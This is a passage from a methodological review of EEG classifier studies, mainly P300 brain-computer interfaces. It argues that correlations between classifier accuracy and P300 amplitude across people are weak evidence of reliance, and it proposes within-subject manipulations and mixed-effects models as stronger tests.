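Under the Gaussian model, accuracy should follow the ratio of amplitude to noise more closely than amplitude alone. *Assessing the information content of ERP signals in schizophrenia* (Bae, Leonard and colleagues, 2020) examined this ratio in a task that did not focus on the P300. People with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers remembered one, three or five items from one side of a display. A classifier used the pattern of voltages across the scalp to tell which side they were remembering.

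Accuracy was strongly related to the ratio of memory-related activity to noise. Noise was similar in the schizophrenia and comparison groups, although one might expect people with schizophrenia to have noisier responses and therefore lower accuracy. When people had only one item to remember, accuracy was higher in the schizophrenia group. Earlier research had found that memory-related activity is also larger in that group under the same condition.

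This result, together with Artzi and Shriki's results from nine speller users, supports measuring noise as well as amplitude. It also shows that a group difference in accuracy can come from the signal even when noise seems the obvious explanation.

### Recent studies with neural networks

In *Interpretable Fuzzy Modeling Reveals Population-Level Representation Differences in P300 Brain Computer Interfaces*, Jiang, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to look at what a network had learned. Their network compares each epoch with a set of learned prototypes. The model is "fuzzy" because several prototypes can contribute to the answer, each in proportion to how well it matches the epoch. The researchers can convert the prototypes back into waveforms and inspect them.

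They trained the network on recordings from seven earlier datasets, covering 19 people with ALS, 15 autistic people and 78 neurotypical people. Average accuracy was 87% and 88% in the two ALS datasets, 86% in the autism dataset and 90 to 92% in the four neurotypical ones. The prototypes differed between the groups, including at times when the P300 normally occurs.

Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the network was less accurate in the clinical groups because those groups' P300s were smaller or later. They compared groups and left it to future work to correlate each person's accuracy with that person's P300. The datasets also used different displays and procedures. Since these are plain accuracies, a dataset with rarer targets can score higher even if its epochs are no easier to classify. The prototypes give some evidence about what the network learned, which a correlation with accuracy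 can't provide, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the prototypes don't establish a causal neural mechanism.

In *Active Task Engagement Enhances Auditory Brain–Behaviour Prediction From Single‐Trial EEG*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the data needed for the correlation test but used them for another purpose. They recorded 47 men who either ignored a series of tones or pressed a key when they noticed a particular kind of change. EEGNet, trained separately for each person, distinguished changed tones from standard ones with an average accuracy of 65 to 69% during passive listening and 74 to 80% during the active task. The researchers confirmed that a P3b appeared in the active task.

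They then correlated EEGNet's accuracy with behaviour instead of with the P3b. Their behavioural score was the share of targets a person detected divided by the person's reaction time. For large changes in the active task, this score correlated with accuracy at 0.49 to 0.62. This shows that the network's accuracy reflected something relevant to performance, which could be the P3b but could also be the key presses. People who detected more targets pressed the key more often, and average reaction times were 380 to 500 ms, so many presses fell within the 500 ms of data that the network received after each tone.

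### Latency estimated by the classifier

Studies of latency have focused on jitter. *Classifier-based latency estimation* (Thompson, Warschausky and Huggins, 2012) introduced the method that Mowla and colleagues based their jitter estimates on. The method sets the latency of each epoch to the time shift that gives the highest classifier score.

Mowla and colleagues tested three classifiers, including a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to compress its input and then classifies the compressed version. With this network, estimated jitter correlated with spelling accuracy at −0.87, so the relation isn't limited to linear classifiers. The researchers also predicted each person's accuracy from the relation in the other six people, with a typical error of 13 to 14 percentage points. They calculated that an error of about 8 points was unavoidable because each test sentence contained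 so few characters. They had excluded two of the original nine participants for poor performance, so it is unclear how well the method would work for people who struggle with a speller.

*P300 latency jitter and its correlates in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* applied the same method to six people with ALS and nine without. Jitter was higher in the ALS group, and people with more jitter performed worse in both groups. The people with ALS also had smaller ERPs, and jitter correlated with features of the ERP. Real jitter could explain this by flattening the averaged response, but a weak response could explain it equally well by inflating the jitter estimate.

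A simple calculation shows how the correlation can arise without any jitter. Suppose the method tries shifts up to 100 ms in either direction. In a proportion q of the epochs, the classifier recognises the response and gives its highest score to a shift of zero. In the rest, noise determines the best shift, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 200 ms range. The variance of the estimates is then

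variance = (1 − q) · 200²/12

If the classifier recognises the response in 90% of one person's epochs and only 50% of another's, the standard deviation of the estimated latency is 18 ms for the first person and 41 ms for the second. The second person appears to have more than twice as much jitter, although the true latency was constant in both. Accuracy also depends on how often the classifier recognises the response, so estimated jitter and accuracy would have a strong negative correlation.

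This calculation doesn't require the response to be a P300. If a classifier relied entirely on the N200, people with a weak N200 would have scattered latency estimates and low accuracy, even if their P300 was large and consistently timed. The method also assumes that the whole ERP shifts together, as Mowla and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't separate the P300 from neighbouring components. Jitter estimated this way can help predict who will spell accurately, but it is very weak evidence that the classifier relies on the P300. To test reliance, researchers should estimate latency without the classifier, for example by matching single epochs at Pz to a P300 template, and check how far noise inflates the result.

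In *Influence of P300 latency jitter on event related potential-based brain-computer interface performance*, Aricò, Aloise and colleagues (2014) went beyond a correlation to investigate why people spell less accurately with covert attention, when they attend to a symbol without looking at it. The usual explanation was that looking away removes early visual responses that help the classifier. Aricò and colleagues suspected that the timing of the P300 also becomes less stable.

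Accuracy was lower when jitter was higher. It was also lower with covert attention even when the researchers disregarded the early visual responses, so those responses could not explain the whole difference. When they corrected the recordings for jitter, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant. This is better evidence than a correlation between people, because the researchers changed the timing and observed the effect on accuracy. Some doubt remains, because a non-significant difference may not be zero, and shifting whole epochs to line up the P300 also lines up any other component that moves with it.

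### What the researchers wanted to know

In these eleven studies, only Jiang and colleagues aimed to describe what a classifier had learned, and they did not correlate accuracy with the P300. Aricò and colleagues wanted to explain why accuracy differed between two ways of using a speller. Most of the other studies were meant to predict who could use a device, compare groups of people or check that a method worked.

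Those aims require less from the correlation. Theta power can help identify people who will struggle with a speller whether or not the classifier relies on it. A researcher who cites the same correlation as evidence of reliance needs to rule out other explanations that were irrelevant to the original study's aim.

| Study | People and classifier | Correlation with accuracy | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
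| Ehinger and Bonasch | 40 adults; DeepConvNet | Amplitude of seven components: 0.29 to 0.58 | Explain why some people can't use an interface |
| Mak and colleagues | 20 people with ALS; SWLDA | RMS amplitude: 0.48; negative peak: −0.44; theta power: −0.45 | Find suitable speller users |
| Halder and colleagues | 40 healthy people; SWLDA | Visual speller, signs reversed: P300 0.05; N200 0.47; late peak 0.46 | Predict speller performance from a short test |
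| Herrera-Diaz and colleagues | 17 healthy people; SVM at each time point | P3a: 0.84; mismatch negativity: −0.67 | Check a method for use in coma |
| Bae and colleagues | People with schizophrenia and healthy people; scalp-pattern classifier | Strong relation with signal relative to noise | Compare memory signals between groups |
| Jiang and colleagues | 112 people in three groups; fuzzy network | None with the P300 | Compare what the network learned in each group |
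| Ma and colleagues | 47 men; EEGNet | None with the P3b; behaviour: up to 0.62 | Predict behaviour |
| Mowla and colleagues | 7 healthy people; two linear classifiers and an autoencoder | Jitter estimated by the classifier: −0.85 to −0.90 | Predict speller accuracy |
| Aricò and colleagues | Speller users with overt and covert attention | Jitter: negative | Explain lower accuracy with covert attention |

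## Check why a correlation can mislead in either direction

A classifier can be more accurate for people with a larger P300 without using the P300 at all, and it can depend entirely on the P300 even when its accuracy doesn't correlate with P300 size.

### A correlation without reliance

Suppose that attention enlarges both the P300 and an earlier component, B, and that a classifier uses only B. Deleting the P300 from the epochs would leave all its scores unchanged. Across people, the amplitudes of the two components correlate at 0.7, as they would if each correlated with attention at √0.7, or 0.84. Accuracy correlates with B at 0.9, and whatever else affects accuracy is unrelated to the P300. Accuracy then correlates with the P300 at

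0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

This is higher than any of the seven correlations that Ehinger and Bonasch found. The two amplitudes would need to correlate at only 0.47 to produce the average of those seven correlations, 0.42.

### What partial correlation can and can't fix

The usual remedy is to measure B as well and compute a partial correlation. This is the correlation between accuracy (A) and the P300 (P) that remains after subtracting what a straight-line fit on B predicts for each:

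r_AP·B = (r_AP − r_AB · r_PB) / √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_PB²)]

If the researcher measures B perfectly, the numerator is 0.63 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0, so the partial correlation correctly shows that the P300 adds nothing.

But every measure of B contains error. If its reliability is 0.7, both correlations that involve B shrink by a factor of √0.7. The correlation with accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.753, and the correlation with the P300 falls from 0.7 to 0.586. The correlation between accuracy and the P300 stays at 0.63, so the partial correlation is

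(0.63 − 0.753 × 0.586) / √[(1 − 0.753²)(1 − 0.586²)] = 0.189 / 0.533 = 0.35

The noisy measure captures only part of the variation in B, and the P300 is a proxy for the rest. The table shows how often a study would wrongly find a significant partial correlation.

| Reliability of the measure of B | Partial correlation with the P300 | False positives with 40 people | False positives with 100 people |
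|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 17% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 86% | over 99% |

A larger sample makes the problem worse because it makes the leftover correlation easier to detect. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found the same pattern in simulations of psychological research. False positives were most common when samples were large and reliability was moderate, and the rate sometimes approached 100%.

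They recommend structural equation models, which estimate relations between the underlying quantities instead of the noisy measures. In this example, the correction amounts to dividing the two correlations that involve B by √0.7, which restores them to 0.9 and 0.7 and brings the partial correlation back to zero. But the researcher has to know the reliability. Someone who assumed it was 0.8 would still get a partial correlation of 0.19. Split-half reliability also accounts only for random error. If the researcher measures B at one electrode and the classifier uses it across the whole scalp, the measure can be highly repeatable and still miss part of what the classifier uses.

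The same arithmetic can also make the classifier appear to use a component that it doesn't. If the classifier used only the P300, and the researcher measured the P300 with a reliability of 0.7 and B perfectly, B would have a partial correlation of 0.35 with accuracy. No correction can account for a confound that nobody measured.

### Where the confounding comes from

Attention is the most obvious source of a misleading correlation. A person who concentrates on the letter task probably has a larger P300, but also a deeper N200 and quicker, more regular button presses. Alertness may have a similar effect, and it could explain why theta power predicted accuracy in Mak and colleagues' study. Ehinger and Bonasch found near-zero correlations between tasks, which is evidence against a stable trait. Kessler and colleagues used EEGNet on the same recordings and largely confirmed this result for accuracy,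 with a significant correlation in only one of 21 pairs of tasks. But attention can lapse in one ten-minute task and recover in the next, and Ehinger and Bonasch list poor attention and misunderstanding the task among the possible task-specific causes.

Noise can create a correlation too, particularly if the researcher divides P300 amplitude by noise. Under the Gaussian model, that ratio should predict the accuracy of a classifier that uses the P300, but noise lowers accuracy whichever component the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier uses only B, and the logarithms of P300 amplitude, B amplitude and noise are independent and have equal standard deviations. The log of the P300's ratio to noise then correlates at 0.5 with the log of the classifier's d′, only because both amplitudes are divided by the same noise. If the standard deviation of log noise is twice that of the log amplitudes,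 the correlation is 0.8. Researchers should therefore also report how accuracy correlates with amplitude and with noise separately.

Neighbouring components such as the N200 are real examples of B, and filtering can create artificial ones. Kessler and colleagues note that high-pass filters with cutoffs above about 0.3 Hz add deflections of opposite polarity before and after a component. Filtering a P300 can therefore create an artificial negative dip near the time of the N200, and a larger P300 produces a larger dip. Ehinger and Bonasch filtered their network's input at 0.5 Hz, so it may have contained such dips. A network that used the dip would depend on the P300 in the original recording but not necessarily on the voltages in the P300 window. In many of the versions of the data that Kessler and colleagues prepared, classifiers performed above chance during the baseline period. They recommend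 testing the baseline routinely, because above-chance accuracy there can reveal a processing artifact.

Button presses are hard to separate from the P300 because both follow the decision that a stimulus is a target. When someone responds slowly, some of the movement-related activity comes after the epoch ends, so the classifier can't use it. If attentive people have a larger P300 and respond faster, accuracy can rise with P300 amplitude because more of the movement-related activity falls inside the epoch. Researchers can avoid this by having people count targets silently or delay their response until after the epoch.

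Eye movements can distort both the measured P300 amplitude and the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a person blinks during the P300 window in 30% of target epochs and 10% of non-target epochs, and each blink adds an average of 10 µV to that window at Pz. The blinks then add 2 µV to the measured difference between targets and non-targets. A classifier that labels every epoch with a blink "target" and every other epoch "non-target" has a balanced accuracy of (30% + 90%)/2, or 60%. In the Gaussian model, a genuine 5 µV difference in 10 µV of noise gives the same accuracy. If people differ in how much more they blink after targets, measured P300 amplitude and accuracy will correlate even if nobody has a P300.

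Zhang and colleagues check for this by subtracting the voltage below the eyes from the voltage above them, which magnifies blinks and cancels most brain activity. They then compare how often and when blinks occur in each condition, since a difference in timing alone can separate the classes. In their data, standard correction reduced these differences but usually didn't remove them completely. Asking people to delay blinking until they have responded, as in most of the ERP CORE tasks, may concentrate blinks late in the epoch. Correction also removes only the voltage that the eyes produce. As Zhang and Luck point out in their 2025 study of artifacts, a blink or eye movement changes what the person sees, and the brain's response to that change stays in the recording.

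### Removing the artifacts

If a classifier's accuracy came mainly from eye and muscle signals, removing those signals from the recordings should lower it. Kessler and colleagues found that eye and muscle correction had no clear effect on EEGNet's accuracy in the P300 task, but a third kind of cleaning lowered it.

They corrected eye and muscle artifacts with independent component analysis (ICA), which splits the recording into separate sources and rebuilds it without the unwanted ones. They also used autoreject, a program that repairs or discards parts of the recording with extreme voltages. The table shows where each step significantly affected EEGNet's accuracy.

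| Cleaning step | Tasks with a significant effect on EEGNet | Significant in the P300 task? |
|---|---|---|
| Eye correction | Visual search | No |
| Muscle correction | Left or right button press; unusual sounds; visual search | No |
| Autoreject | All except word pairs | Yes |

Muscle correction had a large effect in the button-press task. Accuracies there fell into two separate groups, and the lower group apparently consisted of the versions with muscle correction. Across the experiments, however, accuracy varied much more between people than between differently cleaned versions of the data, so cleaning choices can't explain most of the variation that a between-subject correlation uses.

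The researchers also trained a simpler classifier, logistic regression, separately at each time point. In this analysis, eye and muscle correction had significant effects in the P300 task too. But they warn against comparing significance between the two methods, because the simpler analysis used one group-level score for each version of the data, so its tests did not account for differences between people.

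Accuracy in the P300 task fell even when Autoreject repaired bad electrodes and kept every epoch, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. Autoreject may have removed either artifacts that helped EEGNet or part of the brain response.

Zhang and Luck used support vector machines and found that blink correction barely affected accuracy on the P300 task. Accuracy also barely changed on the visual search and button-press tasks, unlike in the study by Kessler and colleagues. This could be because Zhang and Luck removed only blinks, trained a separate classifier at each time point, and averaged many epochs before classification, which dilutes occasional artifacts. They caution that their results may not apply to deep networks. Accuracy did drop slightly on a task that required the classifier to tell errors from correct responses, when they combined blink correction with rejecting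 extreme epochs. People blinked differently after errors, so the original accuracy was probably too high.

Other studies of neural networks have also had mixed results. In *The More, the Better?* (2025), Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues trained 4,800 models on EEG processed in different ways. Models trained on raw recordings always ranked last on average, but light processing that left artifacts in seemed to work better than more thorough cleaning. In contrast, Kessler and colleagues found that EEGNet performed well above average on unprocessed data.

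For the P300 task, these results suggest that blinks and muscle activity are not the main source of accuracy. They don't rule out the other confounds, because these cleaning methods are not designed to remove the N200, the visual response or the brain activity involved in pressing a button. Kessler and colleagues also retrained the classifier on each version of the data, so it could have learned to use another signal in place of blinks.

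### Reliance without a correlation

A classifier that uses only the P300 can fail the correlation test for several reasons. The simplest is that its accuracy is so high that it barely varies between people. If d′ ranges evenly from 4 to 6 across people, accuracy ranges only from 97.7% to 99.9%. With 40 targets and 160 non-targets per person, random error then accounts for more than half of the variation in measured accuracy. The visual speller in the study by Halder and colleagues had this problem, since most people spelled every letter correctly.

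The P300 may also vary too little. If accuracy and amplitude correlate at 0.6 in the general population, and researchers recruit a group whose amplitudes are only half as spread out, the expected correlation falls to

(0.5 × 0.6) / √(1 − 0.6² + 0.5² × 0.6²) = 0.35

This assumes that the other influences on accuracy vary as much as before. A sample of healthy students of similar age could well have a narrower range of P300s than the population.

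Differences in noise can remove the correlation. In the Gaussian model, log d′ is log amplitude minus log noise. If the standard deviation of log noise is twice that of log amplitude and the two correlate at 0.5, the covariance between log amplitude and log d′ is 1 − 0.5 × 2, or zero, in units of the variance of log amplitude. A stronger correlation between log amplitude and log noise would make this covariance negative, so people with a larger P300 would tend to be harder to classify. Large differences in noise are realistic, since Zhang and Luck found almost twice as much noise in recordings from a community sample as in those from college students, though the two groups also differed in the number of electrodes.

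Scaling the input can weaken the correlation between accuracy and P300 amplitude in microvolts. Kessler and colleagues rescaled the epochs before training EEGNet, with a method that divides the signal by a running estimate of its spread. A researcher who measured the P300 before this step would be comparing accuracy with an amplitude the network never received.

A correlation can also miss a real effect when the relation is curved, for example when accuracy falls for both unusually early and unusually late P300s. A poor measure of the P300 can hide an effect as well. If a late P300 falls partly outside the measurement window, a classifier trained on that person's own data can still use the full response, so the person appears in the scatter plot with a small P300 and high accuracy.

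These problems can combine. If log noise varies independently of log amplitude and twice as much, the correlation between amplitude and accuracy is 0.45 before any measurement error. Measurement error, with reliabilities of 0.93 for amplitude and 0.63 for accuracy, reduces it to about 0.34. About two out of three studies with 20 people would then find no significant correlation, even though the classifier uses only the P300.

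#### A network that separated groups with similar P300s

A study of lie detection shows that a missing amplitude difference can easily mislead. In *Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to identify valuables, such as a ring and a watch, by touch. Half of them also secretly stole one of the items. Everyone then read the names of the valuables on a screen during an EEG recording, with the word "banknote" as the target. The stolen item, called the probe, should evoke a larger P300 in a guilty person than the other valuables do. For each innocent person, the researchers chose one of the valuables as the probe.

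The P300 to the probe averaged 8.2 µV in the guilty group and 6.1 µV in the innocent group, but the difference was not significant. A conventional test compared each person's P300 to the probe with their P300 to the other valuables. It correctly identified half of the guilty people and 97% of the innocent ones, for an overall accuracy of 73.5%. Linear discriminant analysis, the most accurate of the four simpler classifiers, reached 75%. A network called ShallowNet reached 80% and EEGNet reached 86.7%, each tested on people not in its training data. With 60 people, the 95% confidence interval for EEGNet's accuracy runs from about 76% to 93%.

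The groups' P300s may well have differed, so we can't conclude that EEGNet must have used something other than the P300. The averages are about 0.65 standard deviations apart, a difference that a study of this size could easily miss. Even so, the Gaussian model predicts only about 63% accuracy for a classifier that uses just the P300 to the probe.

EEGNet's input contained each person's responses to the probe, the other valuables and the target, and its first filters covered all three together. In the guilty group, the P300 was significantly larger for the probe than for the other valuables, at 8.2 µV against 5.8 µV. In the innocent group, both averaged 6.1 µV. People also vary in overall P300 size, which obscures the difference between the groups. A network could cancel much of that variation by subtracting the response to the other valuables from the response to the probe. EEGNet could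 therefore have relied heavily on the P300 even though the amplitude of one response did not separate the groups.

EEGNet could also have relied on the N200. In guilty people, the voltage in the N200 window averaged 0.8 µV for the probe and 2.8 µV for the other valuables, while in innocent people the two were nearly equal. The researchers' selection procedure also took most of the simpler classifiers' features from the N200. The button press is a less likely explanation because people responded only after a later word appeared, outside the part of the recording that EEGNet received. Kim and colleagues did not test which parts of the input EEGNet used, leaving that to future work.

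### Differences between people and the workings of one classifier

All these cases arise because a between-subject correlation concerns why accuracy is higher for some people than for others, while reliance concerns how a trained classifier's output changes when one part of its input changes. The correlation can therefore change with the choice of participants even if the classifier's reliance stays the same.

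Consider a linear classifier that adds the amplitudes of the P300 and B with equal weight. Changing either component by 1 µV changes the score by the same amount. Suppose everyone has the same noise, the two amplitudes are unrelated across people, and accuracy is in the range where it rises almost linearly with their sum. Accuracy then correlates with P300 amplitude at

SD_P / √(SD_P² + SD_B²)

where SD_P and SD_B are the standard deviations of the two amplitudes across people. In a group where the P300 has a standard deviation of 4 µV and B has one of 1 µV, the correlation is 0.97. In a group with those values reversed, it is 0.24. The classifier is identical in both groups and relies on the P300 to the same extent.

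### How much support a correlation gives

A defender of the test can reply that the correlation might have turned out to be zero, so finding one must count for something. That is correct. How much it counts depends on how likely the same result would be if the classifier did not rely on the P300. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds of reliance after the result = odds before × P(result if reliance) / P(result if no reliance)

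The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the result favours neither side.

If reliance on the P300 produces a true correlation of 0.42, a study of 40 people has a 78% chance of finding a significant positive correlation. The table shows how much that finding supports reliance, depending on the true correlation expected without reliance. The last column is calculated as if reliance and no reliance were equally likely before the study.

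| True correlation without reliance | Chance of a significant positive result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of reliance after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 31 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 1.7 | 62% |
| 0.42 | 78% | 1.0 | 50% |

The correlation is strong evidence in the top row because that row assumes nothing else links the P300 to accuracy. This is unlikely, since attention, noise, neighbouring components and button presses could all link them. Without direct evidence against these alternatives, a likelihood ratio between about 1 and 3 seems fair. A researcher who began at even odds would then be 50% to 75% confident that the classifier relies on the P300.

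Testing more people doesn't solve the problem. With 200 people, a true correlation of 0.3 would be significant about 99% of the time and one of 0.42 practically always, so a significant result would have a likelihood ratio of about 1. The size of the correlation could help distinguish the two explanations only if they predicted different sizes, but both are compatible with a wide range.

A non-significant result is also modest evidence against reliance. In the study of 40 people, it would occur 22% of the time if the classifier relied on the P300, and 97.5% of the time if it didn't and the true correlation were zero. That would lower the probability of reliance from 50% to 19%. The probability would fall only to 30% if confounding produced a correlation of 0.3 without reliance. It would fall only to 44% if noise differences or a poor measure reduced the correlation expected under reliance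 to 0.2, and the correlation without reliance were zero.

Confirming a prediction that the rival explanations don't share would provide stronger evidence that the classifier relies on the P300. If a classifier trained on other people relies on the P300, its accuracy should fall when a person's P300 is either earlier or later than the training group's. Differences in general alertness would not obviously cause a fall in both cases. If this pattern had a 60% chance of appearing with reliance and a 10% chance without it, finding it would give a likelihood ratio of 6. The N200 could still produce the pattern if its timing varied with the P300's, so researchers would need to measure both latencies.

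## Test whether the output follows the P300 when it changes within people

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by changing the P300 within each person and checking whether the classifier's output changes with it. Skull thickness, electrode fit and a person's usual noise level are the same in both conditions, so they can't explain why the output differs between them.

Suppose person X has a P300 of 12 µV when targets are rare and 8 µV when they are common. Person Y has a thicker skull, so Y's P300 is 6 µV and 4 µV in the same conditions. Another component, B, is 6 µV in X and 3 µV in Y in both conditions. A classifier that uses only B is more accurate for X than for Y, so its accuracy rises with P300 amplitude across people, but each person's output is the same in both conditions. If a classifier uses the P300, its output falls for both people when targets become common. It falls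 less for Y because the thicker skull also shrinks the change in the P300.

The comparison also needs fewer people than a between-subject correlation, for which 20 are far too few. With 10 µV of noise and 40 targets per condition, the measured change in one person's amplitude has a standard error of 2.2 µV. Averaging over 20 people reduces the standard error to 0.5 µV, so a change of 2 µV is easy to detect if it is about the same in everyone.

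Electrode gel dries and people get tired during a recording, so researchers should vary the order of the conditions from person to person.

### Separate each person's average from the changes around it

A mixed-effects model can estimate the two kinds of relation separately:

outputᵢⱼ = a + β_B·x̄ᵢ + β_W·(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is person i's P300 amplitude in condition j, x̄ᵢ is that person's average across conditions, and outputᵢⱼ is the classifier's average output for that person's targets in that condition. The constant a is the same for everyone, uᵢ is a constant specific to each person, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining error. The slope β_B describes how the output differs between people with different average amplitudes, as a between-subject correlation does. The slope β_W describes how the output changes when a person's amplitude moves above or below their own average, so it is the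 relevant slope for judging whether the classifier relies on the P300. A model that uses xᵢⱼ without separating the person's average from the deviations around it generally estimates a mixture of the two slopes.

The model should let β_W differ between people, since some people, like Y, will respond less than others. A model that assumes the same slope for everyone tends to produce significant effects too often.

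The analysis should include only targets. Targets have both a larger P300 and a higher classifier output than non-targets, so combining the two classes would produce a positive within-subject correlation even if the classifier relied on a different signal.

Correlating the output with P300 amplitude epoch by epoch brings back the problem of shared noise. If a classifier used only an earlier positive response whose noise correlated at 0.5 with the noise in the P300 window, its output would correlate at about 0.5 with the voltage in that window, even if neither response changed. Comparing conditions set by the experimenter avoids this problem, because noise can't determine which condition an epoch belongs to.

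### Use the graded output as well as accuracy

A larger P300 can raise a classifier's score for every target, but the label changes only for epochs close to the threshold. In the Gaussian model, detecting a small change in amplitude from the labels takes more targets than detecting it from the scores, by a factor of

p(1 − p)/φ(d′/2)²

where p is the accuracy and φ is the height of the standard Gaussian curve. The factor is about 1.7 for a person at 69% accuracy and nearly 8 for a person at 98%. The loss is even worse for letter accuracy, which may be one reason why Mak and colleagues found no significant within-subject correlation.

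A network's output probability q barely changes when it is near 0 or 1, so it is easier to analyse as log odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). Accuracy or the AUC is still worth reporting, because a manipulation can raise the output for targets and non-targets equally without making them easier to tell apart.

### One network and three ways of changing the P300

Solon and colleagues tested whether EEGNet's output followed the P300 under three manipulations. Each time, they applied the network to the experiment left out of its training, using 65 overlapping one-second windows around each stimulus. The output was the probability that a window contained a response like those to targets in the training data. They compared this probability with the P300 averaged over six parietal electrodes.

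The first manipulation varied how similar other images were to targets. Eighteen people watched two images per second and looked for people holding weapons. Some of the other images showed unarmed people, and most showed nobody. Both the P300 and the network's output were smaller for images of unarmed people than for targets. Button presses can't explain this difference, because participants only counted silently in these runs. The network had not learned the difference from its labels either, because any such images in its training data had the same label as targets.

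In *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*, Marathe, Ries and colleagues (2015) had analysed the same experiment with a linear classifier trained on each person's own data. The late positive response to unarmed people again fell between the responses to targets and to empty scenes. The classifier's output was graded too, since it labelled 39% of the unarmed people as targets and scored them closer to the threshold than the other two kinds of image.

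However, the images themselves differed, and participants had to act on only one kind. Marathe and colleagues found that the responses to armed and unarmed people were similar between 200 and 400 ms but differed between 400 and 600 ms. That timing fits the P300, but also other activity involved in choosing and counting a target.

The second manipulation was the time between targets. Seventeen people watched five office scenes per second and pressed a button when they saw an object such as a chair. The average gap between targets ranged from 1.8 to 17.4 seconds. Both the P300 and the output were smaller when the gap was shorter. This comparison is cleaner because the same kinds of object served as targets at every gap. But with short gaps, the response to one target can run into the next epoch, and with long gaps, people may be less ready to respond. Solon and colleagues also analysed only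 detected targets, and people missed 44% on average. If the miss rate differed between gaps, the remaining targets may not be comparable.

#### Mental workload

The third manipulation was mental workload. Sixteen people followed a red ring around a grid of letters and pressed a button whenever it surrounded a T instead of an L. In some runs they also heard digits, and in the hardest version, a 2-back task, they had to respond when a digit matched the one two places earlier. The P300 was smaller and later during the 2-back task than in silence. The network's output changed in the same way, though the change was clearer in its height than in its timing.

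Solon and colleagues argue that the delay by itself didn't lower the output. The response in the 2-back task came closer to the timing at which the network's output was highest, so the delay alone should have raised the output.

The output was also more sensitive than the P300 measure. The difference in P300 amplitude between silence and the 2-back task gave a p-value of about 0.01 with all the trials, and the output gave the same p-value with only a quarter of them. The test pooled trials from everyone, so neither p-value fully accounts for differences between people. The output may be more sensitive because the network measures the P300 better by combining many electrodes and moments, or because it also detects other effects of workload.

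*The Impact of Task Demands on Fixation-Related Brain Potentials during Guided Search* (Ries, Touryan and colleagues, 2016) reports several such effects in 14 people from this experiment. From silence to the 2-back task, the early visual response to non-targets fell from 11.5 to 10.5 µV, reaction times rose, and the P300's latency rose from 506 to 589 ms. The P300's amplitude fell from 5.2 to 3.9 µV, but it did not differ significantly across the five conditions.

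In *Isolating Discriminant Neural Activity in the Presence of Eye Movements*, Touryan, Lawhern and colleagues (2017) trained a separate linear classifier for each of six brain regions and then combined them. Workload significantly changed the combined classifier's scores for targets (p = 0.026) but not its AUC (p = 0.33), so its AUC alone would not have shown the effect. Workload also lowered the AUCs of the regional classifiers, with no significant difference between regions, so the effect was not clearly specific to the parietal region, where the P300 is largest. Pupils also widened with workload, which suggests higher arousal.

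#### Slow responses and a flattened average

Solon and colleagues divided trials from the office scenes into fast, medium and slow thirds by reaction time, with averages of 0.43, 0.54 and 0.74 seconds. The averaged P300 was much lower and wider in the slow third than in the fast third, but the network's output peaked at about the same height in both.

This is consistent with a network that tolerates jitter. Reaction times had a standard deviation of 135 ms in the slow third and 51 ms in the fast third. If P300 timing varied as much as reaction times, and each P300 had a width (standard deviation) of 60 ms, the jitter formula predicts that the averaged P300 would be only about half as high in the slow third as in the fast third, even if the single-trial responses were equally large. Averaging would then have flattened the P300, and the network's output would be the better guide to what happened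 on each trial.

Activity related to the button press could also explain the later output on slow trials, since it would come later too and most slow presses still fell within the network's one-second window. The output peaked roughly 100 ms later in each successive third, as the P300 did, while the average reaction time rose by 112 ms and then by 200 ms. This slightly favours the P300, but a few very slow presses could have inflated the last average.

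The comparison may also partly reflect differences between people. Reaction times in the medium third had a standard deviation of only 31 ms, which suggests that everyone had the same cutoffs. If so, fast responders contributed more trials to the fast third and slow responders more to the slow third. Setting the cutoffs separately for each person would solve this.

In the fourth experiment, sixteen participants searched for people and tables in a video of a drive through a city, sometimes in fog. The averaged P300 looked the same in clear and foggy scenes, and whether participants' eyes reached the target quickly or slowly, but the network's output differed in timing and shape. Solon and colleagues believe that later eye movements and on-screen scores obscured the P300 in the average, and that the network recovered it. That is plausible, but without another measure of the P300 in those trials,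 we can't tell whether the network was responding to the P300 or to something else.

### When the P300 grows and accuracy falls

Kirchner and Kim (2018), in *Multi-Tasking and Choice of Training Data Influencing Parietal ERP Expression*, found that a larger parietal response doesn't always come with higher classifier accuracy. Thirteen people held the wheels of a tilting labyrinth game while words appeared on a screen behind it. They hit a buzzer when they saw "PRESS" and ignored both a similar rare phrase, called the deviant, and frequent standard messages. In the single task they kept the ball still, and in the dual task they played the game.

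The positive response to targets at the parietal electrodes CPz and Pz was larger in the dual task than in the single task. The researchers trained a linear SVM to distinguish all three kinds of stimulus using the voltages at 62 electrodes from 600 to 800 ms. Its balanced accuracy was 67% in the dual task and 73% in the single task (chance is 33%). But a classifier that used only CPz and Pz to separate targets from standards was more accurate in the dual task (72%) than in the single task (64%).

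These two scores use different electrodes and different classes. The three-class score also falls when deviants are harder to recognise, and the share of deviants labelled correctly fell from 48% to 42%. But the classes can't explain the whole reversal, because accuracy for targets against standards with all 62 electrodes was also slightly lower in the dual task (93% compared with 94%).

The Gaussian model shows why a larger parietal positivity may hardly change the accuracy of a classifier that uses every electrode. An accuracy of 64% corresponds to a d′ of 0.7, and 94% to 3.1. Suppose the two parietal electrodes add their information independently to that of the other 60. If their accuracy rose from 64% to 72% and nothing else changed, the full classifier's accuracy would rise from 94% to less than 95%. A small loss of information from the other electrodes could easily cancel this gain.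 People hit the buzzer after an average of almost 0.8 seconds, so the full classifier could probably use movement-related activity. That activity may have stood out less when their hands were already busy with the game.

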